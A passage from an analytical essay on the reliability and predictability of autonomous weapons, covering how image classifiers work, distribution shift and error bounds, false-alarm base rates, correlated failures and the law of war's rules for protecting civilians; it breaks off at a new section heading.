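# The reliability and predictability of autonomous weapons in war, and the risk to civilians

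## Autonomous weapons, reliability, predictability and the rules that protect civilians

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on and normally sets in advance what kind of object it may attack and in what area. Because that person does not choose the individual target, they may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news channel Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

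Weapons of this sort predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to shoot down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), describes how it searches, detects, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute survey of what armed forces had or were developing, found 154 existing weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets on their own, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

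Most of these weapons defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming fire. The ICRC's later position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), describes current use as mainly against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. It also warns that armed forces are loosening those constraints. A good record under the current constraints is therefore weak evidence of how the weapons will perform under looser ones.

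The reliability and predictability of autonomous weapons are easily confused. A weapon is reliable if it works as its designers intended, and predictable if its user can foresee what it will do at a particular place and time. A reliable weapon can still kill people whom its user never meant to attack.

### The steps of an attack

Suppose an armed force wants to destroy an armoured vehicle with a small drone. Somebody or something has to do five jobs:

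1. Navigate: bring the drone to the area and keep it there.
2. Sense: collect data on the surroundings with cameras, radar or other sensors.
3. Classify: work out what each object in the data is.
4. Select: settle on one object as the target.
5. Engage: fire at the target, or fly into it.

Roboticists often describe the same sequence as a loop of sensing, "thinking" and acting. The table shows who does each job in four kinds of system that news reports often lump together.

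| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Last-mile guidance | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot, or autopilot under supervision | Pilot, then software on the final approach | Software, within limits the user sets | Not applicable |
| Sense | Sensors; pilot watches the picture | Sensors; pilot watches until handover | Sensors | Sensors and databases supply the data |
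| Classify | Human | Human; software then keeps track of the object | Software | Software proposes, people check |
| Select | Human | Human | Software, from a category the user has set | Human, often from a list the software proposes |
| Engage | Human | Human commits the drone; software completes the attack | Software | Human orders an attack with a separate weapon |

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it flies itself for much of a mission, because a person still controls the targeting. Last-mile guidance is software that steers a drone through the final stage of an attack on a target a human has already chosen, so that the attack can continue if the pilot loses the radio link. A drone with this software fits the US Department of Defense's definition of a "semi-autonomous" weapon, which is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets,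 that an operator has selected. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or assessments to people, who then decide whether to attack. Sari points out that an autonomous weapon applies force itself and a decision-support system does not, so the legal rules on weapons govern the autonomous weapon directly.

The ICRC observed in 2019 that a software upgrade could be enough to turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. The two may look identical from the outside, and public information often does not establish how involved a human was in a given attack.

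"Selecting" is also less simple than the table suggests. Most experts assume that the operator gives an autonomous weapon a target profile, a description such as "armoured vehicle with these dimensions and this heat pattern", and the weapon searches for objects that match it. Sari concludes that people and software share the selection even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, because the human chooses the category of target and the machine finds the particular object. Much of the discussion of civilians below concerns the difference between that category and the object the machine finds.

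States have partly agreed on how to describe these weapons. On 4 September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a text that describes such a system as at least one weapon and some technical parts "operating together", which can identify, select and engage a target, and thereby cause death, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Sari finds the wording looser than in earlier drafts. In a network, one sensor may spot the candidate target, another may validate it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. It is therefore not always possible to determine in advance which components make up the weapon, which is a problem for a commander who has to foresee what it will do.

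### How a classifier turns a picture into a label

Older weapons classify objects by rules that a programmer wrote. A typical air defence system fires if its sensors detect an object moving within a certain speed range and on a certain trajectory. Anyone who can read the program can work out what output each input will produce.

Nobody has managed to write rules of that kind for recognising a tank in a camera picture. Developers instead use machine learning, in which a program builds its own model from examples. A computer stores a picture as a long series of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each pixel. To build a classifier that tells tanks, trucks and buses apart, people collect thousands of pictures and label each one correctly. The classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and at first its output is no better than a guess. During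 training, a program feeds in the pictures, compares each output with the human label, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the function returns the right label for most of the training pictures. Developers then test it on labelled pictures they had set aside, and they usually stop the learning before the system goes into use.

In use, the classifier receives a new picture and returns a score for every label, such as 0.89 for tank, 0.08 for truck and 0.03 for bus. The label with the highest score becomes the answer, and its score is the confidence. The ICRC gives the example of a self-driving car whose software identifies an object as "89% stop sign" or "94% pedestrian", and asks what such a figure means for reliability. The same function produces both the label and the confidence, so the confidence does not by itself measure how often the classifier is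 right about similar pictures. Someone has to measure that separately by counting correct and incorrect answers.

Designers set a threshold to turn a score into an action, such as treating an object as a target only if it scores above 0.9. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives (objects wrongly labelled as targets) but more false negatives (real targets that the system misses). No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the classifier separates the categories perfectly. A false positive can lead a weapon to attack a bus, whereas in a car it causes needless braking.

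A classifier's mistakes may not resemble human ones, because it has no concept of what a tank or a bus is. It relies on whatever patterns in the numbers happened to go with the label. The ICRC gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cats sitting on chairs, which may recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or label an empty chair as a cat. If a kind of object was missing from the training pictures, such as the ambulance in the example above, the classifier will still give it scores for tank, truck and bus unless the designers have built in a way to reject it. This is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use.

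### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended task without failure, under stated conditions. Predictability is how well the user can foresee what the system will do, and with what effects, in the circumstances of a particular use. The ICRC distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, which is knowing how the system works, from predictability in a broad sense, which is knowing the outcome.

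An anti-personnel landmine can be reliable even though its effects are hard to predict. A well-made mine detonates practically every time something above a certain weight presses on it, and it is predictable in the narrow sense that its mechanism works as expected. Yet the soldier who lays it cannot say who will step on it, or when. The chance that the victim is a soldier depends on who walks along that path while the mine is there, and no improvement to the fuse will change it. The severe harm this caused to civilians led states to prohibit anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997.

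Loitering weapons that attack radars can be reliable but unpredictable. Such a weapon circles over an area until it detects a particular radar signal, then dives at the source. It may do so every time, but the user still does not know which radar it will hit, where that radar is, or whether civilians live nearby. A system can also be predictable in how it generally works and what effects it has, but unreliable because it often breaks down.

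With a mine or a rule-based gun, uncertainty about the outcome comes from the surroundings. Machine learning also weakens predictability in the narrow sense, because developers and users do not know exactly what a trained classifier has learned.

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the user and the setting. A reliability figure that leaves these out is of very little use to a commander. Even a simple measure, such as how often a rifle jams, varies with where the rifle is used and who uses it. The same rifle jams more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. In the desert, a trained marine who keeps the sand out of it will have fewer jams than a careless owner. A sandstorm can make a reliable rifle unreliable within an hour.

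Wood uses this point to defend autonomous weapons against blanket objections. In the radar example, a missile homes on the strongest radio source and so hits a civilian transmitter in a mixed area. Wood thinks the missile has misbehaved predictably rather than malfunctioned, and that the fault lies with whoever used it there. He also thinks that sending a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench, within tight limits of place and time, could be permissible, much as shelling the trench would be.

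The argument is persuasive where the user knows the setting. A commander who has been watching a trench can judge who is in it. The argument is weaker for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, because using a weapon this way means not knowing what it will encounter, and more training will not change that. Wood and the ICRC largely agree on the underlying facts. Both say the outcome depends as much on the surroundings as on the machine, and the ICRC likewise recommends limits on the task, targets, area and duration to make the consequences easier to foresee.

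### A ship at sea and a street under fire

A structured setting has few kinds of object, little clutter and conditions known in advance. Missile defence at sea comes close to this. Few things in the sky around a warship move like an anti-ship missile, and a missile must approach the ship at speed to hit it, so the sensor measures very nearly the same feature that makes the object a threat. Civilians are mostly absent. Even so, the ICRC notes that air defence systems under human supervision have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could stop them.

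Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, sets the open sky against a city street in war. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, and in 2009 he authorized fire on what every report told him was the enemy; two Rangers were wounded. He does not claim that people get this right. His point is that a street demands a different kind of decision. Several things change at once:

- Clutter. Rubble, parked cars and burned-out vehicles fill the picture and partly hide whatever stands behind them. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that the performance of automatic target recognition fell rapidly as surroundings became more cluttered.
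- Civilians. They are present, and they move unpredictably. A child crouching at the roadside may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, to take Ramos's example, and the pixels can be much the same in each case.
- Damage. A shelled building or a truck without its roof no longer looks as it did when somebody took the training pictures, and the street itself may change between morning and evening.
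- Weather. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that bad weather degraded recognition as well. Wood mentions glare from snow, which hinders optical sensors, and thick foliage, which masks heat.
- Deception. Fighters camouflage themselves and hide among civilians. An enemy who learns what the software responds to has every reason to imitate it or avoid it, so yesterday's error rate may not hold tomorrow.

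Bad weather and decoys also occur at sea, but there they are mostly not combined with a civilian population and with targets whose status depends on what a person is doing or intends to do. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the feasibility of autonomy depends on whether developers can state the task as a mathematical problem and can map or model the operating environment in advance. The task of hitting an object that is approaching at a given speed is easy to state mathematically, but the task of hitting the people who are taking part in the fighting cannot be stated that way.

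### What the law requires an attacker to know

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Its three main rules for protecting civilians from attack are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) states them in detail. To follow any of these rules, an attacker needs some knowledge before the attack.

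Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 41 also prohibits attacks on fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. An attacker therefore has to know what the target is and that this weapon, used in this place, will strike it and not something else. Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt.

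Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must therefore estimate who and what will be near the target at the time of the strike, what the explosion will do to them, and how much the target matters at that moment. A classifier that correctly labels a tank provides no information about the people in the house behind it.

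The precautions in Article 57 put the other two rules into practice. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must therefore know enough to verify the target beforehand and be able to notice if the facts change.

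An attacker using an ordinary guided missile verifies a particular target before launch, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon knows only the category of target at that point. Sari reads the ICRC as requiring the operator to complete verification before activating the weapon. He argues that the operator cannot fully do so, because the duty applies to the actual person or object attacked and so continues until somebody or something has identified that person or object. Proportionality is affected too, because the rule applies to harm from attacks on military objectives, so an attacker has to verify the target before weighing the harm. If Sari is right, either a human or the machine has to do part of the checking after launch, or the user has to choose a setting so confined that little is left to check. A ship's crew under missile attack is in roughly that position, but a company commander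 who sends a searching drone into an inhabited town is not.

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two years to develop an instrument, but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding one. States have not adopted the ICRC's proposals to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The expert text of September restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that the final version of that text dropped the references to predictability and reliability after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a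 treaty and regrets the omission. Attackers must still foresee enough to satisfy the three rules, but the text sets no standard for how reliable or predictable a weapon must be before they may use it.

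## Theory: why a system that passes its tests can fail in a conflict zone

A test on labelled pictures kept out of a classifier's training is good evidence of how reliable the classifier is, provided that the pictures are an independent random sample of what it will meet in use. With 10,000 such pictures, the measured error rate will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one in at least 95% of tests. This standard statistical result holds for any classifier, even one whose inner workings nobody understands.

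A system can pass its tests and still fail in war because the data it meets there may differ from the data it learned from. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) explains that standard learning methods assume the data in training and the data in use have the same distribution, meaning that each kind of input occurs as often in one as in the other and has the same labels. Its example is a spam filter trained on someone's work e-mail. If the same person installs it on a private mailbox, it may treat many personal messages as spam, even though nothing in the software has broken. An armed force has a harder problem than the mailbox owner because it cannot collect data from a battle that has not happened yet.

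### Four kinds of distribution shift

Let x be the picture a sensor records and y its correct label, military or civilian. p(x) is how often each kind of picture occurs, p(y) is how often each label occurs, and p(y given x) is the chance that a given kind of picture has a given label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses this notation to define covariate, label and concept shift. Adversarial shift also involves an opponent who reacts to the classifier.

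| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Battlefield example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x), the mix of pictures | p(y given x), the correct label for each picture | Smoke or snow covers vehicles that the training pictures showed in clear weather |
| Label | p(y), the share of each label | p(x given y), the look of each kind of object | The front moves into a town, where civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones |
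| Concept | p(y given x), the correct label for the same picture | p(x), the mix of pictures | Pickups that families drove last month now carry weapons under the same tarpaulins |
| Adversarial | Whatever the enemy chooses to change, in response to the classifier | Nothing the user can count on | Camouflage hides a real launcher while a decoy draws fire |

Covariate shift often has ordinary causes. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings that vibrate, more fog than the designers allowed for, and machines used in places their makers did not plan for, such as a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. The correct label for each picture stays the same, so a perfect classifier would remain accurate, but real classifiers are best at the kinds of picture that were plentiful in training. Pictures of burning streets are scarce because collecting them is dangerous.

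With pure label shift, the classifier misidentifies each kind of object as often as it did in testing, but a larger share of its alarms are false if real targets have become rarer. Concept shift is harder to deal with because the same picture now needs a different label. A better camera or a larger network does not help if the correct label depends on facts the picture doesn't show, such as who loaded the truck and where it is going.

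An enemy can cause any of these changes deliberately, and will look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes two civilian experiments of this kind. Researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign to make the 3 look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an object-recognition program classified the apple as an iPod. Testers would not have predicted either error from a high average score on ordinary signs and fruit.

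### An upper limit on the error in use

How much accuracy can a shift cost? The best-known answer is an inequality that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers with two labels:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

or, in symbols, εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ for a classifier h. "Source" means the data the classifier learned from, and "target" means the data it receives in use, which has nothing to do with the target of a weapon.

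An ordinary test measures the source error. The divergence is how far apart the two distributions are, counting only differences that could matter to this family of classifiers. Two classifiers in the family may disagree with each other at different rates on the source data and the target data. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair, so it runs from 0 to 2. The best joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

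The inequality follows from three bounds. The error of h in use is at most the error of that best classifier in use plus the rate at which the two disagree in use. By the definition of divergence, that rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree on the source data. Their disagreement rate on the source data is at most the sum of their errors on that data.

An engineer with unlabelled pictures from the test range and the front can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier, from a suitably rich family, to guess which place each picture came from. The estimate is 0 if this classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. Suppose it is wrong about 20% of the pictures from each place. The divergence is then 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, and half of that is 0.6. For a weapon classifier with a 2% error on the range, the inequality would therefore limit the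 error at the front to 62% plus the best joint error, which is too high to give much assurance. The real error could be much lower, perhaps 3%, because the inequality gives only an upper limit.

For large neural networks, the theorem's ceiling on the error rate is too high to be of much numerical use. The version for finite samples adds an allowance that grows with the complexity of the family of classifiers. With a complexity (VC dimension) of one million and one million pictures from each place, the allowance is more than 20, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what someone would have to know before relying on a test result elsewhere.

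The best joint error is the part that captures concept shift. Suppose pickups make up 10% of what the sensor sees both on the test range and at the front, and they look identical, but all of them are civilian on the range and military at the front. Any classifier will then mislabel all the pickups in one place or the other, so the best joint error is at least 10%. Nobody can detect this from the pictures alone, so someone has to find out what the pickups at the front are used for.

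Nobody can calculate the limit before a war, because estimating the divergence requires pictures from the coming battlefield, and estimating the best joint error requires correct labels for those pictures. Footage from exercises and other wars can stand in for them, but nobody knows how far it differs from the coming war. Later mathematics has not solved this problem. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues tabulate contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. They also list impossibility results, some of which hold even if the correct label for each picture never changes. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without some information about the shift.

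Some of the changes a war brings are predictable rather than arbitrary, and an engineer who knows that the next war will bring snow can prepare the system for snow. Once the fighting starts, an armed force can also collect unlabelled pictures and track how far they diverge from the training data.

Researchers differ on how suddenly a system is likely to lose accuracy. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) describes autonomous systems as brittle and says they may "fail, and fail badly" outside the bounds of their programming. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues instead that the performance of deep neural networks falls only gradually as inputs become less familiar. But it also finds that, even on familiar inputs, well-known image classifiers fail orders of magnitude more often than the components engineers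 typically certify for critical systems.

If the decline is gradual, average accuracy should fall only slightly on a front that is a little unfamiliar, which is consistent with the inequality. But the classifier can still misidentify one kind of vehicle every time, and even a small rise in false alarms can do great harm where real targets are rare.

### Rare targets and false alarms

The predictive value of an alarm is the share of objects labelled as targets that really are targets. It depends on the system's sensitivity (the share of real targets that it labels as targets), its false positive rate, and how common targets are. The following numbers are invented, and each row describes 1,000 objects.

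| Setting | Military objects | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 500 | 95% | 1% | 475 | 5 | 99% |
| Test range in smoke | 500 | 80% | 5% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| Town | 10 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Town in smoke | 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

In clear weather, the classifier is exactly as good in the town as it was on the range, but about half of its alarms in the town are false. Smoke on the range lowers the predictive value much less than moving to the town does. In the town with smoke, roughly six in seven alarms are false.

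The odds that an alarm is correct equal the ratio of military to civilian objects multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. On the range, the odds are 1 × 95, or 95 to 1. In the town, they are 1/99 × 95, or slightly less than even. For 99% of alarms to be correct in the town with the same sensitivity, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%, or one false alarm for every 10,000 civilian objects. They would need a great many trials to show that they had achieved this.

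The relevant ratio is the one among the objects that the weapon examines, and the user has some control over it. A commander who confines the search to a road that only enemy supply trucks use faces a ratio close to the one in the top row of the table. But a longer search raises the risk of a false alarm, because a drone that circles for hours may examine the same bus many times. If each look had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten looks would be nearly 10%.

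Scharre describes a real case involving the US Patriot air defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. US Army investigators called this 18% rate unacceptable. But friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, and with 60 batteries deployed, there were potentially millions of occasions on which a battery could have misjudged one of them. The failure rate per occasion was therefore tiny. Mistakes still made up a large share of the engagements because friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles.

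### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar objects

A classifier often becomes less confident when it receives a strange input, but the way a typical classifier calculates confidence does not guarantee this.

The network first produces a raw score for each label. It then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the confidences always add up to 1, even if the picture shows none of the labelled objects. Raw scores of 2 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus become confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a piece of farm machinery shows the same patterns three times as strongly, its raw scores are 6, 3 and 0, and the confidence for tank rises to 0.95. Training adjusts the network to separate tanks from trucks and buses, but usually doesn't teach it to recognise when an object is unlike anything in the training pictures. Such an object can therefore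 still get a high confidence for tank.

Scharre cites a 2015 study by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune of neural networks that recognised ordinary objects about as well as people do. The networks labelled images that look to a human like static or wavy lines as animals and other things, with confidence above 99.6%. The researchers had made the images to fool the networks, so the study does not measure how often such errors occur by accident, but it does show that a network can label a meaningless image with high confidence. Scharre worries that people cannot easily predict mistakes so unlike human ones.

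Developers can use labelled pictures to improve a classifier's calibration, so that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. This match holds for the distribution the pictures came from, and label shift, a change in how common each type of object is, is enough to break it. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test range where half the objects are military, and it returns 0.95 for a certain vehicle, which is odds of 19 to 1 that the vehicle is military. In a town where 10 objects in 1,000 are military, the odds for the same picture are only 19 to 99, a probability of about 0.16. The classifier would still return 0.95, so a weapon with a firing threshold of 0.9 would attack the vehicle.

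### Why copies of one program fail together

Armed forces buy many copies of a weapon, all running the same software. Suppose 100 drones each make one decision, with a 5% chance of error. The average number of errors is five whether the drones fail independently or together, but if they always fail together, there is a 5% chance that all 100 will err at once.

Suppose each of 100 drones has a 5% chance of making an error. If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always be close to five. The chance that more than ten drones err is about 1%, and the chance that all 100 err is about 1 in 10^130. If the errors come entirely from a shared flaw that the same conditions trigger in every drone, there is a 95% chance of no errors and a 5% chance that all 100 drones err. Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. For n drones with error chance p and a correlation ρ between any two drones'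 errors, the variance of the number of errors is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 100 drones, even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by about 11.

A commander cannot tell from the average error rate whether drones running the same software will fail separately or together. A test may not reveal this either, because running 100 copies in the same weather against the same vehicles is closer to one trial than to 100. An enemy who finds an input that defeats one drone can probably use it to defeat the rest.

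Scharre considers this a central difference between machines and people, because human mistakes are idiosyncratic and thousands of soldiers along a front are very unlikely to make exactly the same one. That seems right for errors of perception, but a false report that everyone believes can lead a whole unit to fire on the wrong target, as it did with Ramos's platoon. Machines with the same flaw will fail together only if they all meet the conditions that trigger it, and drones over different towns in different weather may not all do so on the same day.

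### The argument that some failures are inevitable

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues more generally that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used to build and test it. Conflict is harsh, changeable, complex and adversarial, which makes all four conditions hard to meet. Users therefore cannot always expect the performance seen in testing. Some failures are inevitable, but users cannot anticipate what they will be, so the report calls them "known unknowns".

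Holland Michel's conclusion matters most for the soldiers who use such a system. Popular Science explains that if testing has shown that a targeting camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can look out for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators close together for a group of people, and testing never revealed this, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the attack. Errors can also pass from one system to the next. A reconnaissance drone with bad data may report that an area is probably free of civilians, and soldiers in a hurry may act on the report without checking it. Building weapons that attack only other machines does not fully solve the problem, because a weapon with incomplete data about a building may still hit the people inside.

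Announcing the report, UNIDIR (2021) quoted Holland Michel as calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", and unique in that respect. The claim needs some qualification, because engineers can foresee many types of failure, such as confusion in fog, even if they cannot foresee the particular case. Calling failures "inevitable" also leaves open how often they will happen. Other complicated machines fail in unexpected ways too, which is the starting point of Scharre's argument.

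Scharre relies on the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled may be rare, but are bound to happen over a long enough period. The parts of a complex system can affect each other in ways the designers did not expect. If the system is also tightly coupled, a failure spreads quickly from part to part and leaves little time to step in.

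At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the stuck one. Each fault was simple and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

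Military systems also fail unexpectedly. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew the line existed, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing can reduce programming errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rate would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA removed all the errors from the space shuttle's software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and took teams of engineers an enormous amount of work.

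The two Patriot accidents fit the theory fairly well. In the first, the software classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, the system for identifying friendly aircraft failed, and the human operator approved the shot. In the second, interference probably created a false missile track. The operator brought the battery to "ready" without realising it was in automatic firing mode, and the battery fired a missile that hit an American F/A-18.

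Scharre argues that the harm a failure does depends on how long the weapon can keep failing before someone corrects it. He compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a place where its operator expects a particular radar, while the Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook civilian radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be far more likely to find one. But each can destroy only one wrong target, whereas a reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition, and so could every other drone of the same type.

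A serious limitation of normal-accident theory is that it does not predict how often accidents will happen. Airliners are also complex and tightly coupled, yet Scharre accepts that accidents in commercial aviation are rare. An inevitable accident is no reason to reject a weapon if it happens only once in a thousand years. But airlines became safe over decades of routine flying, in which everyone involved wanted the aircraft to arrive safely and engineers could correct each fault as accidents exposed it. An autonomous weapon will be used less in any one set of conditions, and an enemy will be trying to make it fail.

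A person approved the Patriot's attack on the Tornado, which also complicates Scharre's comparison between autonomous weapons and those that need human approval for each attack. Approval can still limit the damage, as Scharre argues, because the operator can stop after the first mistake.

### Better data, more sensors and holding fire

Engineers have some strong replies to this. The most obvious is to collect better data. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training that combines old data with labelled examples from the place of use. If the new examples get a weight of α and the old ones 1 − α, the gap between the error that the training minimises and the error in use is at most (1 − α) × (½d + λ). With a weight of 0.8 on pictures from the front, only a fifth of the original penalty for the shift remains. But putting too much weight on a handful of pictures increases sampling error, so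 the best weight depends on how many new pictures there are and how much the old and new data differ.

This is a good reason to expect weapons to improve during a war, but it offers little protection at the beginning, when no labelled pictures from the front exist. Later, somebody still has to establish what each vehicle was, which is hard from the air and harder after a strike has destroyed the vehicle. The enemy will also adapt to the new version.

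Developers can also make artificial pictures of rare situations. Hodge and colleagues describe methods that generate examples close to the edge of the training data, which can fill gaps in conditions the designers already have in mind. Their example is a rare traffic sign that appears in too few training pictures for the software to learn it. More pictures could fix that. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe is a different problem, because the designers never meant the car to handle such signs.

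Robust training is a more general precaution. In one version, the developer chooses a distance and trains the system for the worst distribution within that distance of the training data. A larger distance covers more possible wars but makes the system more cautious, which somewhat reduces its performance. Li and colleagues find that the developer can choose the distance sensibly if they know something about how large the shift will be, and that a related method can do better if they know the shift's direction but badly underestimate its size. The paper applies these methods to managing stock under uncertain demand, where the size and direction of a shift are easier to guess than in a war.

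Adding sensors can greatly improve reliability if they fail independently. Suppose the drone in the town carries a camera and a radar, each with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and fires only if both indicate a target. Sensitivity falls to about 90%, but the joint false positive rate falls to 0.01%, which raises the predictive value from 49% to about 99%. If half of each sensor's false alarms come from objects that trigger both, such as large metal farm machinery, the joint false positive rate is about 0.5% and the predictive value only about 65%.

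In a common-mode failure, one event defeats several safeguards that seemed independent. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where a tsunami higher than the flood wall knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. Smoke or heavy rain can degrade more than one sensor at a time, and an enemy can build a decoy to fool several. Extra sensors may not help with concept shift, since a pickup has much the same shape and heat whoever is driving it. Self-driving cars also miss obstacles, even though no enemy is hiding them. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) reports an analysis of crashes in San Francisco, where companies have driven these cars more than anywhere else. Missed detections were one of the four general crash modes it found.

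The remaining reply is that the weapon can hold fire if the input looks unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors of unfamiliar input that are built into the classifier from those that run as separate programs around it. A built-in detector is more efficient, but its performance is tied to that of the classifier it is supposed to check. Either kind can hand the decision to a person or trigger a safe fallback. When a weapon is attacking, holding fire is usually the safe option for civilians, whereas a self-driving car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. Holding fire is also dangerous for a ship's missile defence, because the incoming missile may hit the ship.

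Abstention should work best against covariate shift, where the pictures look different from those in the training set, though experiments are needed to show how well it works in practice. It is much weaker when the pictures look normal. In the town, each bus may closely resemble the buses in the training set, and only the proportion of buses has changed. Software could detect this change over many pictures, but not from one. An effective decoy and the pickup with weapons under its tarpaulin also look familiar.

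Even a useful detector leaves the user with a trade-off. In the example of the town in smoke, 8 alarms are correct and 49.5 are false. If abstention removed 80% of the false alarms and 20% of the correct ones, the predictive value would rise from 14% to 39%, and most of the remaining alarms would still be false. The developers could make the detector stricter, but so much looks unfamiliar in a war that the weapon might then nearly always hold fire, which would make it of little use to the force that bought it. Choosing the threshold sensibly requires error rates from the front, which nobody has when the war begins.

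## Laboratory experiments on recognition under changed conditions

Researchers cannot measure error rates on a future front, but they can train a system, change one condition, test it again and count the errors. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 did this with radar images of vehicles, drone photographs of people, underwater signals and robot arms. Some changes reduced accuracy by only a few percentage points, while others, including one as ordinary as nightfall, reduced it severely.

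### Radar images and the ground around the vehicle

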